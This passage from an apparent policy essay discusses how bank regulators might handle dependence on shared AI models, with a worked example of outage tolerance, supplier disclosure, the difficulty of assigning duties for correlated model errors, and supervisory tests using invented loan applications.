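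A bank can test whether it could cope with losing an AI model without knowing why the model became unavailable. Suppose the model reviews 500 suspicious payments an hour, and the bank's tolerance is eight hours. The bank needs two hours to assemble staff, so 1,000 payments are waiting when they start. If the staff can review 600 an hour, they reduce the backlog by 100 an hour and need ten more hours to clear it, or twelve in total, so the bank fails the test. If they can review 670 an hour, they clear it in just under eight hours in total and the bank passes.

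The words "all the supplier's other customers" stop a bank from counting on spare capacity that everyone else would also want. The bank would need a guaranteed share of a rival supplier's capacity, its own system or enough trained people. "Without relying on that supplier" is harder to check, because a bank may buy software from a company that uses somebody else's model, so two products with different names could depend on the same developer. The rule would need a companion process-based rule requiring suppliers to disclose which models and cloud services they use. The consortium is already working with an industry group to make AI supply chains more transparent.

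### Where the same form breaks down

The template is much harder to complete for silent shared errors. A first attempt might say that when a bank's model makes the same mistake as other banks' models, the bank shall correct the mistake before it causes serious harm. But a bank cannot tell when this is happening, because its own decisions look normal and it doesn't see its competitors' decisions. Even if it could compare them, agreement might mean that all the models were right.

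It is also unclear who should have the duty. NERC can give each grid operator a share of the total frequency response because it knows how much the whole grid needs. Nobody has worked out how much shared AI error would be tolerable, so a regulator has no total to divide among banks. A bank might choose the most accurate model available, test it carefully and still add to the problem because its competitors chose the same model.

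A regulator could instead require diversity, for example a second model from a different developer. That would help with outages, unless both models ran on the same cloud service. It would help less with errors, since models from different developers often make the same ones. It could also make decisions worse if banks had to use a less accurate model just to be different.

Banks could be given narrower duties, such as recording which version of a model made each decision, so that they can find the affected customers once somebody discovers an error. They could also have to report such errors quickly so that others can check for the same fault.

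Supervisors could go further and send every bank the same 1,000 invented loan applications with known correct answers, then count how many most banks get wrong. That would give them a repeatable way to measure shared errors. It would work best where the right answer is clear, such as whether an application breaks a lending rule. Supervisors would have no answer key for whether a borrower will repay in ten years. They could also test only for mistakes they had already thought of.
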